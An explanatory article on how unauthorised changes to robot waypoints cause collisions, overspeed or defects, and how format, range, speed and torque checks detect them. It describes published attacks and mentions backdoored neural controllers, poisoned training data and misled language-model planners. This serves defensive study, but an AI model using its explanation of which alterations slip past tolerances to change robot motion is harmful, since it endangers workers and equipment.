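# Altered robot trajectories: how changed waypoints cause unsafe motion and how physical constraint checks detect them

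## How a robot turns waypoints into motion

A robot arm follows a list of waypoints, which are positions it has to pass through, usually each with a time. A person or a planning program writes the list, a controller calculates the motion between waypoints, and motors carry it out. If someone changes the list after planning and before execution, the controller will follow the new list as closely as it would have followed the old one. The arm may then hit an object, move too fast near a person or do its job badly.

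One defence is the constraint check, which tests whether a motion stays within stated limits. These limits can come from what the joints can do, the obstacles around the robot, or the rules that protect people nearby. How much a check can detect depends on the information available where it runs, and that information changes between the task and the motors. For example, a planner works with a map of the obstacles, while a motor drive works with electric currents.

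### A small example arm

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a configuration as the set of all joint values that completely determines the shape of the robot at any time. For a factory arm with six rotary joints, that means six angles. The example arm in the following sections has a rotary joint that turns it on its base and a sliding joint that moves its tip in and out, so two numbers, an angle and a reach, determine where every part of it is. Seen from above, the arm is a thin line from the base to the tip.

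Its task is to swing through a quarter turn, from A to C, past a post:

| Waypoint | Time | Angle | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 s | 0° (0 rad) | 0.9 m |
| B | 1 s | 45° (0.785 rad) | 0.5 m |
| C | 2 s | 90° (1.571 rad) | 0.9 m |

The post has a radius of 0.05 m and stands at 45 degrees, 0.8 m from the base, so it fills the space from 0.75 m to 0.85 m in that direction. The arm has to be shorter than 0.75 m when it swings past, and B is included only to ensure this.

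Between waypoints each joint moves at constant speed. The base turns at 0.785 rad/s throughout, while the slide draws in and then pushes out again at 0.4 m/s. Both speeds are below the joints' limits, which are 1.5 rad/s and 6 rad/s² for turning, and 0.7 m/s and 3 m/s² for sliding. At B the tip is 25 cm short of the post's surface. The gap is smallest, at 19 cm, about a quarter of a second before and after B, when the arm is a little longer, so someone who checked only the three waypoints would miss it.

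### Path, timing and interpolation

Lynch and Park (2017), in *Modern Robotics*, a university textbook, build a trajectory out of two parts. The path is pure geometry: a function θ(s) that gives the configuration for each value of a parameter s, running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The time scaling s(t) sets how far along the path the robot is at time t. (Many authors write "time parameterisation" for the same thing.) Put together, they give the trajectory θ(s(t)), and the chain rule gives its speed and acceleration, where a dot stands for a rate of change in time:

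speed = (dθ/ds) · ṡ

acceleration = (dθ/ds) · s̈ + (d²θ/ds²) · ṡ²

If a robot runs the same path in half the time, with every interval halved, its joint speeds double and its joint accelerations quadruple. The timing therefore affects whether the motors can keep up, but not whether the arm hits a fixed post, which depends only on the path. Planning software often handles path and timing separately. LaValle's *Trajectory planning* describes the usual method as first finding a collision-free path and then computing a velocity for each configuration along it.

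A robot fills the gaps between waypoints using a rule called interpolation, so the waypoints alone do not determine its path. Petrík's lecture slides, *Path and trajectory generation*, give the example of a robot picking up a cube. The software locates the cube, computes where the gripper must be, solves for joint angles that put it there and sends the arm to that configuration. The motion the arm follows "depends on the robot", though linear interpolation in joint space, where every joint covers its own distance in step with the others, is common. On arms made by Universal Robots, the programmer chooses the rule from the four move types listed in the company's *Robot basics*.

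A straight line in joint space is generally a curve at the tool. Northwestern University's video lecture *9.1 and 9.2. Point-to-Point Trajectories (Part 1 of 2)* shows this with a two-joint arm. The tip of the example arm also follows a curve. Halfway from A to B, the arm is at 22.5 degrees with a reach of 0.7 m, so its tip is about 9 cm from the midpoint of the straight line between the tip positions at A and B.

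Differences of this size can determine whether the arm collides with something. Suppose the plan held only A and C. Under joint interpolation, the reach would stay at 0.9 m for the whole swing, and the arm would hit the post. If the controller instead moved the tip in a straight line from A to C, the reach would shorten to 0.64 m at 45 degrees, and the arm would clear the post by 11 cm. A collision check that assumes a different interpolation from the controller's therefore checks a different motion from the one the robot will make.

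Joint limits usually apply to each joint separately, so a straight joint-space line between two permitted configurations never leaves the permitted range, as Lynch and Park point out. A straight tool line can leave it, and near certain configurations (singularities) it can also require very high joint speeds. Smooth curves made of cubic polynomials through a series of waypoints may bulge outside the region that the waypoints span. A B-spline, another kind of smooth curve, stays inside that region but may miss the waypoints.

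Constant joint speed also causes a problem at B, where the slide would have to switch instantly from 0.4 m/s inward to 0.4 m/s outward, which no motor can do. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a widely used open-source framework for robot software. Its documentation page *Trajectory Representation* discourages linear interpolation because the velocity jumps at the waypoints. The default ROS interpolator uses linear segments when the waypoints contain only positions, cubic segments when they also contain velocities, and fifth-order segments when they contain accelerations too.

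At its limit of 3 m/s², the example's slide takes 0.27 s to reverse. If that interval is centred on B, the tip gets no closer to the base than 0.527 m, which is 2.7 cm short of the planned 0.5 m and still 22 cm clear of the post. Manufacturers offer this kind of rounding as a feature. FZI's *Universal Robots (UR)* describes a blend radius around a waypoint, within which the arm curves past without stopping. A robot that is working correctly may therefore miss some of its waypoints slightly, and a check that compares the motion with the plan has to allow for the difference.

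The arm could also stop at each waypoint. For a cubic time scaling, Lynch and Park derive a peak speed of 3/(2T) times the distance and a peak acceleration of 6/T² times the distance, where T is the duration of the segment. With one-second segments, the example's peaks are 1.18 rad/s and 4.7 rad/s² for turning, and 0.6 m/s and 2.4 m/s² for sliding. All four are within the limits, though by smaller margins than before, and the path is the same. The worked example keeps the constant speeds because they make the arithmetic easier, and leaves the controller to round the corners.

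### From the task program to the motors

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues found that the product lines of ABB, COMAU, Yaskawa, FANUC and Kuka share a common architecture, which they describe in four levels. The task level holds the user's instructions, the action level turns them into paths, the primitive level computes the trajectory, and the servo level drives the motors. In the ABB controller they examined, one main computer handles the first three levels and a separate axis computer handles the fourth.

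The example plan starts as a task program that amounts to "go from A to C and keep clear of the post". A programmer may write it on a desktop computer with a simulated robot, or steer the real arm to each point with a teach pendant, a handheld unit with a joystick and a screen, and store the joint readings at each one. The planner then chooses a route, adds B to get round the post and sets the times. In the ABB machine, the planner runs on the main computer. In a system built on ROS, it is typically a separate program that sends the result to the motion controller as a message.

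The motion controller interpolates between the waypoints. Half a second into the motion, it computes a desired angle of 22.5 degrees and a desired reach of 0.7 m, and a moment later it computes the next pair. According to Lynch and Park, a typical controller updates hundreds to a few thousand times a second. At a thousand updates a second, three waypoints become about two thousand setpoints.

At every step the controller also reads the joint sensors and subtracts the actual position from the desired one. A common rule, PID control, sets the motor torque from this error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Amplifiers in the servo drives turn the resulting low-power signals into motor current, often with a fast inner loop that measures and corrects the current. The motors and gears then turn the current into force on the joints.

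This feedback makes the arm follow the desired trajectory closely despite gravity, friction and load, but it does not correct errors in the trajectory itself. If B had a reach of 0.8 m instead of 0.5 m, the controller would move the arm toward 0.8 m just as precisely, until the arm hit the post.

The safety controller is separate from this chain. In the ABB robot, it is a board built mostly from discrete circuits and relays. The user cannot program it, and it blocks the robot when a safety-critical condition occurs. It is electrically connected to the pendant's emergency stop and dead-man switch, which the operator must hold down whenever the arm moves in manual mode. Its link with the main computer carries the motors' on/off state, the emergency stop status and the operating mode. The trajectory goes from the main computer through the axis computer to the drives, bypassing the safety controller.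 Quarta and colleagues add that manufacturers have been moving safety functions from fixed wiring into software, so the separation is not equally strict in all robots.

### What a trajectory message holds

Message formats differ between manufacturers, but the one in ROS is public and fairly typical. The outer layer, which ROS's *trajectory_msgs/msg/JointTrajectory Message* (2020) defines, consists of a header, the joint names and a list of points. ROS's *trajectory_msgs/JointTrajectoryPoint Message* lists the five fields of each point. For the example they would look like this:

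| Field | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Coordinate frame and reference time | Start now |
| Joint names | Fix the order of all the numbers below | turn, slide |
| Positions | Radians for rotary joints, metres for sliding ones | A: 0, 0.9; B: 0.785, 0.5; C: 1.571, 0.9 |
| Velocities | Joint speeds at the point | Left out |
| Accelerations | Joint accelerations at the point | Left out |
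| Effort | Force or torque at each joint | Left out |
| Time from start | When the robot should reach the point | 0 s, 1 s, 2 s |

The sender can put this list in a command that also contains tolerances, such as ROS's *FollowJointTrajectory*. A path tolerance limits how far each joint may deviate from the path during the motion. A goal tolerance limits the error at the end, and a time tolerance allows the arm to arrive late. If a joint exceeds its tolerance, the controller aborts the motion, reports an error code and holds the arm where it is. The sample configuration in ROS's *joint_trajectory_controller* allows the first joint an error of 0.05 along the path and 0.03 at the goal, and lets it arrive up to ten seconds late. Setting a tolerance to zero in the command selects the default, and setting it to −1 removes the tolerance.

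These tolerances limit how far the arm may deviate from the commanded waypoints. They detect a worn gear, a blocked joint or a load too heavy for the motors, but not a wrong waypoint, because the arm's motion is compared with that waypoint. The tolerances arrive in the same command as the waypoints, so anyone who can change the waypoints can also change the tolerances.

A new message can also arrive while the arm is moving. By default, the ROS controller continues the old motion until the new one is due to start and discards any new waypoints whose time has already passed. It joins the two motions without a jump in position or velocity, so an observer might notice nothing odd at the changeover.

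The planner passed on only joint values and times. It also took into account the post, the purpose of the task, and the reason B lies closer to the base than A and C, but the message has no fields for these. A later check meant to protect the post therefore needs its own record of where the post stands.

### Mechanical limits and the safety envelope

Two sets of bounds apply to any trajectory. A robot's kinematic and dynamic limits follow from its mechanics and cover each joint's range, speed, acceleration and torque. FZI gives a maximum of 180 degrees a second for most joints of the Universal Robots arms, and 5 m/s for the tool. The four limits of the example arm are also mechanical. The safety envelope is a stricter set of bounds on space, speed, force and distance, which people impose to protect themselves and the equipment, and it can change while the machine stays the same. For example,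 the ABB controller has a manual mode for programming that keeps the robot slower than its motors allow. With a reach of 0.9 m and a turning speed of 1.5 rad/s, the tip of the example arm moves sideways at 1.35 m/s, which is within the limits of its joint but may be far too fast for somebody standing at C. The post is also part of the envelope, since the joints allow the arm to swing through 45 degrees at a reach of 0.8 m.

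## What an altered trajectory is and how it causes harm

Nine numbers define the example arm's swing. Changing one of them changes the motion, and the message contains no record of the old value. The harm depends on which number changes and by how much. Adding one degree at C puts a drilled hole in the wrong place, while losing B drives the arm into the post.

### Authorised, executed and actual motion

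An altered trajectory is one that somebody changed without authority after the planner had finished it and before the robot carried it out. Applying this definition means keeping three motions apart:

- The authorised trajectory is the one that the responsible person or planner released for this run.
- The executed trajectory is the one that the controller interpolates from the waypoints it holds, and that it steers the joints to follow.
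- The actual motion is what the joints do.

At any moment, the robot's total deviation from what it should be doing has two parts:

actual − authorised = (executed − authorised) + (actual − executed)

The alteration is the difference between the executed trajectory and the authorised one. The tracking error is the difference between the actual motion and the executed trajectory. The tolerances in a ROS command limit only the tracking error. If B is moved out to 0.8 m, for example, the alteration at B is 0.3 m, but the tracking error stays close to zero until the arm hits the post.

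The definition compares trajectories rather than lists of waypoints because either can change without the other. Adding a waypoint at 22.5 degrees and 0.7 m, timed at 0.5 s, lengthens the list but doesn't change the motion, because the arm would already pass through that configuration at that time. The motion can also change while every position stays the same. For instance, filling in the empty velocity fields makes the default ROS interpolator replace the straight segments with cubic ones. Swapping the two joint names changes the motion more drastically, because B's values, 0.785 and 0.5, would then mean a reach of 0.785 m and an angle of 0.5 rad.

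Authority matters because plans often change for good reasons. An operator may slow the robot down, or a planner may send a new route halfway through a motion, and neither is an alteration in this sense. It can be hard to establish afterwards who authorised a change. When Quarta and colleagues surveyed robotics experts for their 2017 study, 28% of respondents enforced no access control on the robot's controller, and in many cases employees did not have to account for changes to the program code. Only 20 of the 50 experts replied, so the percentage is rough. Staff at a plant with these practices may be unable to tell which version of a program is authorised.

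### The forms of alteration

| Form | Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a waypoint | C goes from 90° to 91° | The tip stops 16 mm from its target |
| Inserting a waypoint | A new point at 45° and 0.8 m, half a second after B | The tip pushes straight out into the post after about 1.4 s |
| Deleting a waypoint | B disappears | The arm swings into the post after 0.92 s |
| Reordering waypoints | B and C swap places, but the times stay in order | The arm turns twice as fast and hits the post after 0.46 s |
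| Retiming | Every interval halves | The arm makes the same swing at twice the speed |
| Replaying an old plan | The controller receives a plan from before the post was there, straight from A to C | The arm swings into the post after 0.92 s |
| Changing the reference frame | The waypoints are tool positions, and their frame turns by 1° about the base | The tip stops 16 mm from its target |

These forms overlap. For instance, swapping B and C moves both. Naming the forms separately is still useful because they leave different traces in the data.

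A replayed plan contains only genuine values and may have been safe when someone approved it. Changing the reference frame also leaves the waypoints unaltered. A frame is the origin and set of axes from which the controller measures tool positions, such as the corner of a worktable. Programmers use frames so that, when the table moves, they can correct one entry instead of every point. This also means that changing one entry can shift the whole job. The distances between the points stay correct, so comparing the points only with one another would not reveal the change. Waypoints given as joint values, like those in the example message, do not depend on a frame.

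### Faults that look similar

Several other faults, such as false sensor readings, also send a robot to the wrong place while the executed trajectory remains the authorised one. If the sensor on the turning joint reads 5 degrees too high, the controller turns the arm until the reading is 90 degrees, and the arm stops at 85 degrees with its tip 7.9 cm from C. False data injection means replacing genuine commands or measurements with well-formed false ones. The term covers many altered trajectories as well as this case, in which the command is genuine but the measurement is false.

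The controller uses calibration to convert a sensor reading into the true joint angle. A one-degree calibration error and a change of C to 91 degrees both move the tip by 16 mm at C, and an inspector who measured only the finished part could not tell which had occurred. But the calibration error also shifts A and B by one degree.

According to Quarta and colleagues, the sensing equipment passes its calibration data to the controller at start-up, and the controller works from its own copy. If someone changes that copy while the arm is at rest, a motor may move erratically at the start of the next motion. If the change comes during a motion, a controller that supervises speed and position can detect the unexpected movement and stop the robot. Repeating the change would then keep the robot out of service.

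Detuned controller settings increase the tracking error. These settings include the gains, which determine how strongly the motors respond to a given position error. If the gains are too low, the arm lags behind its commanded motion and reaches its target slowly. Badly chosen gains can also make the arm overshoot or become unstable.

A misled planner produces an authorised trajectory that is itself wrong. If a camera places the post 30 cm from its true position, the planner will route the arm around empty space, and every later stage will carry out that plan as written. Attacks that mislead a language model before it writes a robot's plan are in the same category. Comparing the executed trajectory with the authorised one would show no difference.

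It is harder to say whether a trajectory has been altered when the surroundings change. Suppose a worker moves the post 30 cm closer to the base after the planner has finished. The genuine plan now takes the arm into the post after about 0.87 s. This plan is out of date rather than altered, because nobody changed it. A replayed plan can also be out of date, but it was not authorised for this run. Both can cause the same collision. A collision check with a current map could catch both, whereas a comparison with a trusted copy of today's plan would catch only the replay.

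A robot program recorded by steering the arm from point to point consists largely of waypoints, so changing the stored file alters the trajectory, even if the robot runs it weeks later. Other programs store only a goal, and a planner computes new waypoints for each run. Changing the goal takes effect before planning, so it counts as misleading the planner rather than altering the trajectory, though the robot goes to the wrong place in both cases.

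### Three variants of the example

Halving the segment times puts B at 0.5 s and C at 1 s. The base must then turn at 1.57 rad/s, and the slide must move at 0.8 m/s. If the drives can reach these speeds, the tip leaves A at 1.62 m/s, up from 0.81 m/s, and the moving arm carries four times as much kinetic energy.

The planned path is the same as before, but the slide still cannot brake harder than 3 m/s². It needs 0.53 s to reverse at B, twice as long as in the original plan, and gets no closer to the base than 0.607 m. The arm does not hit the post, but the change in timing alone reduces the smallest gap between the tip and the post from 19 cm to 14 cm.

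Deleting B leaves the direct swing from A to C, which looks gentler than the original because the base turns at the same speed and the slide does not move at all. The arm strikes the post with its side. Contact comes when the line of the arm is 5 cm from the centre of the post, which stands 0.8 m from the base:

sin(angle before the post) = 0.05 / 0.8, so the angle is 3.6°

The arm hits the post after turning through 41.4 degrees, which takes 0.92 s, and the point of contact is then moving at about 0.63 m/s. The commanded angle keeps increasing while the post blocks the arm, so the position error grows. The feedback controller raises the motor torque to reduce the error, which presses the arm harder against the post. At 1 s the commanded angle is 45 degrees, but the arm is still at 41.4 degrees if the post holds.

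Moving C to 91 degrees shifts the end of the swing by 0.9 m × 0.01745, or about 16 mm. The base turns about 2% faster from B to C, and nothing collides. If the arm drills a hole at C, the hole is 16 mm out of place, and the same error repeats in every later part until someone measures a hole.

### How the harm comes about

The most obvious way an altered trajectory causes harm is by making the arm collide with something. The example arm can hit the post, but it has too few joints to hit itself. A six-joint arm can fold its forearm into its own base while every joint stays within its permitted range. A changed waypoint may also bring the tool down on the table or the part it is holding.

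The severity of a person's injury depends largely on the mass and speed of whatever hits them. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026), a survey of four-legged robots, gives the example of a 50 kg robot moving at 3 m/s. It carries about 225 joules, as much as a 15 kg weight that has fallen 1.5 m, and can cause severe injury.

A robot arm can kill during its normal cycle. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes an accident on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old employee entered a cell of three robots to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to confirm the problem was gone. The employee watched two complete cycles and walked into one robot's area during the third. The arm came down on the employee's head and pushed it onto a jig, where a probe pierced the skull. The arm was repeating movements it had just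 made twice without incident, and no attack was involved. The danger came from a person and an arm being in the same place at the same time, which an altered trajectory can cause even when the person is standing well clear of the authorised motion.

Excess speed does harm even where the path is clear. At twice the speed, the motors need about four times the torque to accelerate the arm, and a gripper has to hold its part against four times the inertial force, so it may drop or throw the part. Quarta and colleagues point out that repeatedly starting and stopping a servo motor abruptly also wears out the motor and its brakes.

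A trajectory that is harmless by itself may also be dangerous beside another machine. Suppose a second arm works at C and leaves after 1.5 s. Under the authorised plan, the example arm arrives at 2 s, half a second after the second arm has left. With the intervals halved, it arrives at 1 s and hits the second arm. Arriving late can be just as bad, for instance if a conveyor has already carried the part away or a press has begun to close. Even a safe stop is expensive. Quarta and colleagues quote a FANUC vice-president who put the cost of unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 of potential profit a minute.

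An altered trajectory can cause small defects without a collision or unusual speed. A slightly misplaced weld can weaken a car body, and the person injured may be a driver who has never been near the robot. By the time someone is hurt, the factory may have made thousands of similar parts. An intruder who wants to damage a manufacturer's reputation might well prefer such defects to an obvious crash, because an operator who sees an arm hit a post will stop the line.

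### Demonstrations on robots and in simulation

In 2017, Quarta and colleagues divided attacks on industrial robots into five classes according to what the attacker changes, and judged each class against three requirements. Accuracy means that the robot senses and moves within acceptable error. Safety means that operators have correct information and can stop the machine. Integrity, as they use the word, means that the controller keeps bad instructions from damaging the robot itself. This is narrower than trajectory integrity, which means that the robot's actual motion follows its intended path.

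| Attack class | What changes | Requirements at risk | Is the trajectory altered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control loop alteration | Gains, speed limits, or the stored description of the arm and its load | All three | Usually not; the tracking gets worse |
| User-perceived robot state alteration | The status on the operator's display | Safety | No |
| Robot state alteration | The operating mode, the motor state or the stop functions | All three | No |
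| Production logic tampering | The task program | All three | Yes, if the program stores waypoints |
| Calibration parameters tampering | The relation between sensor readings and joint angles | All three | No; the measured angles are wrong |

Only production logic tampering clearly matches the definition of an altered trajectory, but the other attacks can make such a trajectory more dangerous. A false display may lead a person to step within the arm's reach, and a disabled stop function may keep that person from stopping the arm.

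The team tested some of this on an ABB IRB140, a six-joint arm that can carry 6 kg and has to work inside a cage. They halved one gain in the first joint's controller and programmed a straight horizontal movement. The tool's path shifted by less than 2 mm, which they note can be enough to destroy a workpiece in some kinds of machining. The experiment, which often comes up in discussions of altered robot motion, increased the tracking error but left the waypoints unchanged.

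On the same robot, the team made the handheld unit show manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. They also prepared false calibration files intended to make the arm collapse on itself or force its motors past their structural limits, but they did not start the robot. Instead, they showed the files to a technician who normally operated it, and he or she confirmed that the effects would be destructive. This damage is therefore an expert's prediction, unlike the small loss of accuracy, which the team measured.

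*Attacking Digital Twins of Robotic Systems to Compromise Security and Safety* (Carr, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack much closer to an altered trajectory in the strict sense. A digital twin is a software model that runs alongside a real machine and exchanges data with it. In this study, the twin of a Universal Robots UR10 arm sent joint positions to the real arm in the same ROS trajectory format as the example message. The twin turned its shoulder joint through a random angle, and the real arm was supposed to do the same. The researchers changed the shoulder positions in transit, and the real arm kept turning in one direction whatever the twin did.

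They also described changing the speed command of a small mobile robot from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s, which gives the robot 2.25 times the kinetic energy. These demonstrations show that false commands reach the machine and that it obeys them. Carr and colleagues inferred the danger to people from the arm moving in the wrong direction. They measured no forces, and nobody was in the arm's path.

There is less evidence on replayed plans. In *Can ROS be used securely in industry?*, Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues (2020) built an artificial assembly line with six identical Universal Robots arms, most of it in simulation. They tested it by red teaming, in which security specialists attack a system to test its defenses. Three of their four groups of attacks gave them control of most of the robots, although some of the specially protected robots resisted. They explain that in one group, an intruder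 could capture commands and resend them, unchanged or modified, while the operator remained unaware of the robot's true state. Their goal was to control the network and the robots, so they did not study how far an arm would stray or what it might hit.

Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) put the fault inside the controller in a more recent experiment, *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*. They simulated a two-wheeled robot that patrols a shop and returns to a charging station. They trained a neural network to imitate a simple controller, using about 100,000 records of that controller steering toward 200 random targets. The network takes the robot's position, heading and goal, and outputs the two wheel speeds.

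They then added a much smaller network that multiplies both wheel speeds by a single number. This number was close to 1 almost everywhere, so the robot drove normally. Inside a 20 by 20 cm square around the charging station, it changed to 0 in one version and to 10 in another. The robot stopped about 9 cm short of the station when the multiplier was 0, and its wheel speeds jumped when the multiplier was 10.

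To measure how selective the fault was, Younesi and colleagues divided the multiplier's average departure from normal by its range in training. For the tenfold version, the result was 0.925 inside the square and 0.034 outside it. Because the multiplier ranged from 1 to 10, 0.034 corresponds to an average departure of about 0.3, so the hidden network was also changing the wheel speeds noticeably outside the square.

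The simulated motion is also less violent than the word "tenfold" may suggest. The original controller sets the forward speed to 0.2 per second times the remaining distance ahead, so a robot 10 cm from its goal moves at 2 cm/s. Ten times that is 20 cm/s. The simulation has no mass, motor limits or obstacles, so it cannot show whether a real robot would do damage.

The fault here is in the rule that turns waypoints into wheel speeds, as with a detuned gain. The waypoints are still the authorised ones, so this is not an altered trajectory by the definition above. Its physical effect resembles retiming but occurs in only one place, so a test drive elsewhere in the shop could miss it. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports on a demonstration of a hidden fault in a real robot, in which researchers used poisoned training data to make the robot stab a dummy hand.

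### Official advisories and real attacks

Official advisories from 2025 and 2026 warn of weaknesses that could give an outsider control of a robot. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), published on 11 May, describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the control software for the company's robot arms, that would let an outsider run commands on the robot's computer. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and version 5.25.1 fixes it. *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued three days later, lists critical manufacturing as the affected sector and says the software is deployed worldwide. According to the manufacturer's notice, CISA had received no report of public exploitation at the time. Someone with control of the robot's computer could presumably change stored waypoints, but the notice describes no case of this.

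Two advisories from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, cover the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics makes for military and security work. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, from October 2025, reported that the robot accepted certain connections without authentication. A second advisory with the same title, from July 2026, warned that an outsider on the robot's internal network could control its movements, and that nobody had reported a solution. One of its entries, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), states that messages between the operator and the robot lack cryptographic protection, so an attacker on the local network could intercept and manipulate them. This entry is especially relevant to altered trajectories because it describes commands being changed in transit, although the robot is steered by a person rather than following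 a stored list of waypoints.

*Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of publicly known weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software on 2 December 2026. The database contains 255 records specific to robots. The group judged that 81 of these could seriously affect physical safety, and it found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255. It stressed that the safety figure was its own analysis and did not represent proven attacks.

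Criminals have attacked industrial equipment and caused physical effects, although none of the following attacks involved a robot's trajectory. *U.S. Agencies Warn Refrigeration Controller Attacks Could Cause Fires and Inventory Losses* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026, attackers manipulated the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of European supermarkets to spoil food and cause financial losses. Bosch's *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (2026) puts the number of affected French shops at about 700. Quarta and colleagues mention a 2014 attack on a German steel mill that left its operators unable to shut down a blast furnace.

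The skill needed for such attacks may also be becoming easier to obtain. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes demonstrations in an isolated laboratory at the consulting firm Booz Allen. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios on industrial systems that were new to them, and moved physical equipment within minutes.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker causing injury or damage by changing a working robot's waypoints. In *SoK*, a 2025 survey of humanoid robot security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici state that no major public attack on these robots had occurred by then. The absence of reports is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because a successful alteration can look like an ordinary fault. Younesi and colleagues note that people might attribute their robot's sudden movement near the charging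 station to a sensor error. Many plants were also not looking for attacks. In the 2017 survey by Quarta and colleagues, 76% of respondents had never had a professional security assessment, and more than half did not consider a cyberattack on their robots a realistic threat.

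## Checking a trajectory against the robot's own limits

The most basic constraint check compares a trajectory with what the arm can physically do. It requires the waypoints, the robot's current configuration and a model of the arm, but not a map of the surroundings or knowledge of the task. A checker normally starts with the tests that require the least computation, so it can reject a badly formed message without simulating it.

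### Format and starting point

A well-formed trajectory gives one value per joint at every waypoint, names only joints that the robot has, and lists times that increase. ROS's *Changelog for package joint_trajectory_controller* shows that the test for increasing times was added to the controller in 2014. Older ROS source code also rejects waypoints whose lists of positions, velocities or accelerations have the wrong length. By default, the controller rejects a trajectory that ends with a nonzero velocity, according to ros2_control's *Details about parameters*. However, according to ROS, nothing checks whether a message has all the fields that the controller's setup needs, and a missing field may crash the program.

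The first waypoint must also match the arm's current configuration, since the arm cannot jump to a different one. MoveIt, widely used motion-planning software for ROS robots, rejects a trajectory if any joint is further from its first waypoint than a set tolerance, typically 0.01 (radians or metres). At a reach of 0.9 m, a rotation of 0.01 rad moves the tip 9 mm. This test would catch swapped joint names in the example, because the trajectory would then start at an angle of 0.9 rad and a reach of zero. The test checks only the first waypoint, so any alteration that leaves A unchanged will pass.

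Setting the tolerance to zero turns the test off, and users can have an innocent reason to do so. *Invalid Trajectory* (rkeatin3, 2018), a post on a MoveIt forum, describes a script whose plans failed this test when sent in quick succession. A half-second pause between plans solved the problem, presumably because the arm had time to settle.

### Range, speed, acceleration and jerk

The next tests apply to every joint at every moment of the motion:

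q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max

|speed| ≤ v_max, |acceleration| ≤ a_max, |jerk| ≤ j_max

Here q is the joint's position, and jerk is the rate at which its acceleration changes. High jerk makes an arm vibrate. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists these limits for the Franka Research 3, a seven-joint research arm. Its first joint can turn 2.90 rad either way, with a maximum velocity of 2.62 rad/s, acceleration of 10 rad/s² and jerk of 5,000 rad/s³. A command that breaks one of these limits aborts the motion at once.

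A single speed limit is too generous near the end of a joint's range, where the joint still needs room to stop. Franka Robotics therefore lowers the limit as the joint approaches its end position:

v_max(q) = √(2 · d · (q_max − q)) − v_offset

For the first joint, the deceleration d is 6 rad/s² and the offset is 0.66 rad/s. The resulting speed limit stays between zero and 2.62 rad/s. When the joint is 0.2 rad from the end of its range, it may move toward that end at no more than 0.89 rad/s. It may move at full speed only when it is at least about 0.9 rad away. A checker that applied the 2.62 rad/s limit at every position would pass motions that the robot then aborts. People with no bad intent can also trigger this abort. In Fraunhofer's *Joint velocity violation when at joint limits*, a user reports that it can happen when steering the arm by hand control near the end of a joint's range.

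Jerk is harder to test than speed because the result depends on how often the checker samples the motion. A cubic segment that starts from rest begins with its full acceleration, so in theory its jerk is infinite at that instant. If the checker samples the example's turning joint every millisecond, the acceleration rises from 0 to 4.7 rad/s² in one step, which gives a jerk of 4,700 rad/s³. Sampling every 5 ms gives 940 rad/s³ for the same motion, so a jerk limit has to specify the sampling interval.

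### Torque from inverse dynamics

Limits on acceleration are only a rough substitute for limits on the motors, because the torque needed for a given acceleration depends on the arm's posture and load. Inverse dynamics calculates the torque from the motion. Pham and Pham (2017), in *A New Approach to Time-Optimal Path Parameterization based on Reachability Analysis*, write the equation as

τ = M(q) · q̈ + q̇ᵀ · C(q) · q̇ + g(q)

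where q is now the whole list of joint positions, with one dot for speed and two for acceleration, and τ is the list of joint torques. The terms are:

- M(q) · q̈ is the torque that accelerates the arm's mass. M changes with posture, since an extended arm is harder to swing than a folded one.
- q̇ᵀ · C(q) · q̇ covers the centrifugal and Coriolis effects, through which the motion of one joint pushes on another.
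- g(q) is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity.

The checker calculates the joint torques τ along the whole trajectory and compares each one with the minimum and maximum for that joint. On the Franka arm, the maximum is 87 N·m for the first four joints and 12 N·m for the other three.

The equation becomes short for the example arm, which moves horizontally, so gravity does not load either joint. With a 5 kg mass m at the tip and the rest of the arm taken as weightless, it reduces to

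turning torque = m · r² · θ̈ + 2 · m · r · ṙ · θ̇

slide force = m · r̈ − m · r · θ̇²

where θ is the angle and r the reach. Accelerating the base at its limit of 6 rad/s² takes 24 N·m at a reach of 0.9 m, but only 7.5 N·m at 0.5 m. A motor that could supply 20 N·m would manage the second and fail at the first, although both accelerations are the same.

The motor also has to apply torque when the base turns at constant speed. As the slide draws in from A, the mass tends to make the base turn faster, like a skater pulling in both arms, and the motor has to hold it back with 2.8 N·m. Halving the segment times raises this to 11.3 N·m.

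The calculation is accurate only if the model is. If the stored load is 2 kg and the real one is 5 kg, the calculated torques in this example are 60% too low. The equation also leaves out the friction in real joints. The maximum torque varies in practice too, and PlaCo's *Joint, velocity and torque limits*, the documentation of a robot motion library, describes an option that ties the available torque to the joint's speed.

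### When the waypoints are tool positions

If the waypoints are tool positions, the checker must first find joint values that put the tool at each one, a calculation called inverse kinematics. If no such values exist, because a point is out of reach or would require a joint to move past its range, the checker can reject the trajectory without testing its speed.

More often there are several solutions. For example, an arm with a shoulder and an elbow can usually reach the same point with the elbow bent to either side. If the software picks one side for one waypoint and the other side for the next, the joint values may differ by a radian even though the tool positions are only a millimetre apart. The elbow would then swing across between the two waypoints and move the tool off its line. A checker can detect this by comparing the joint values at successive waypoints and rejecting any large change.

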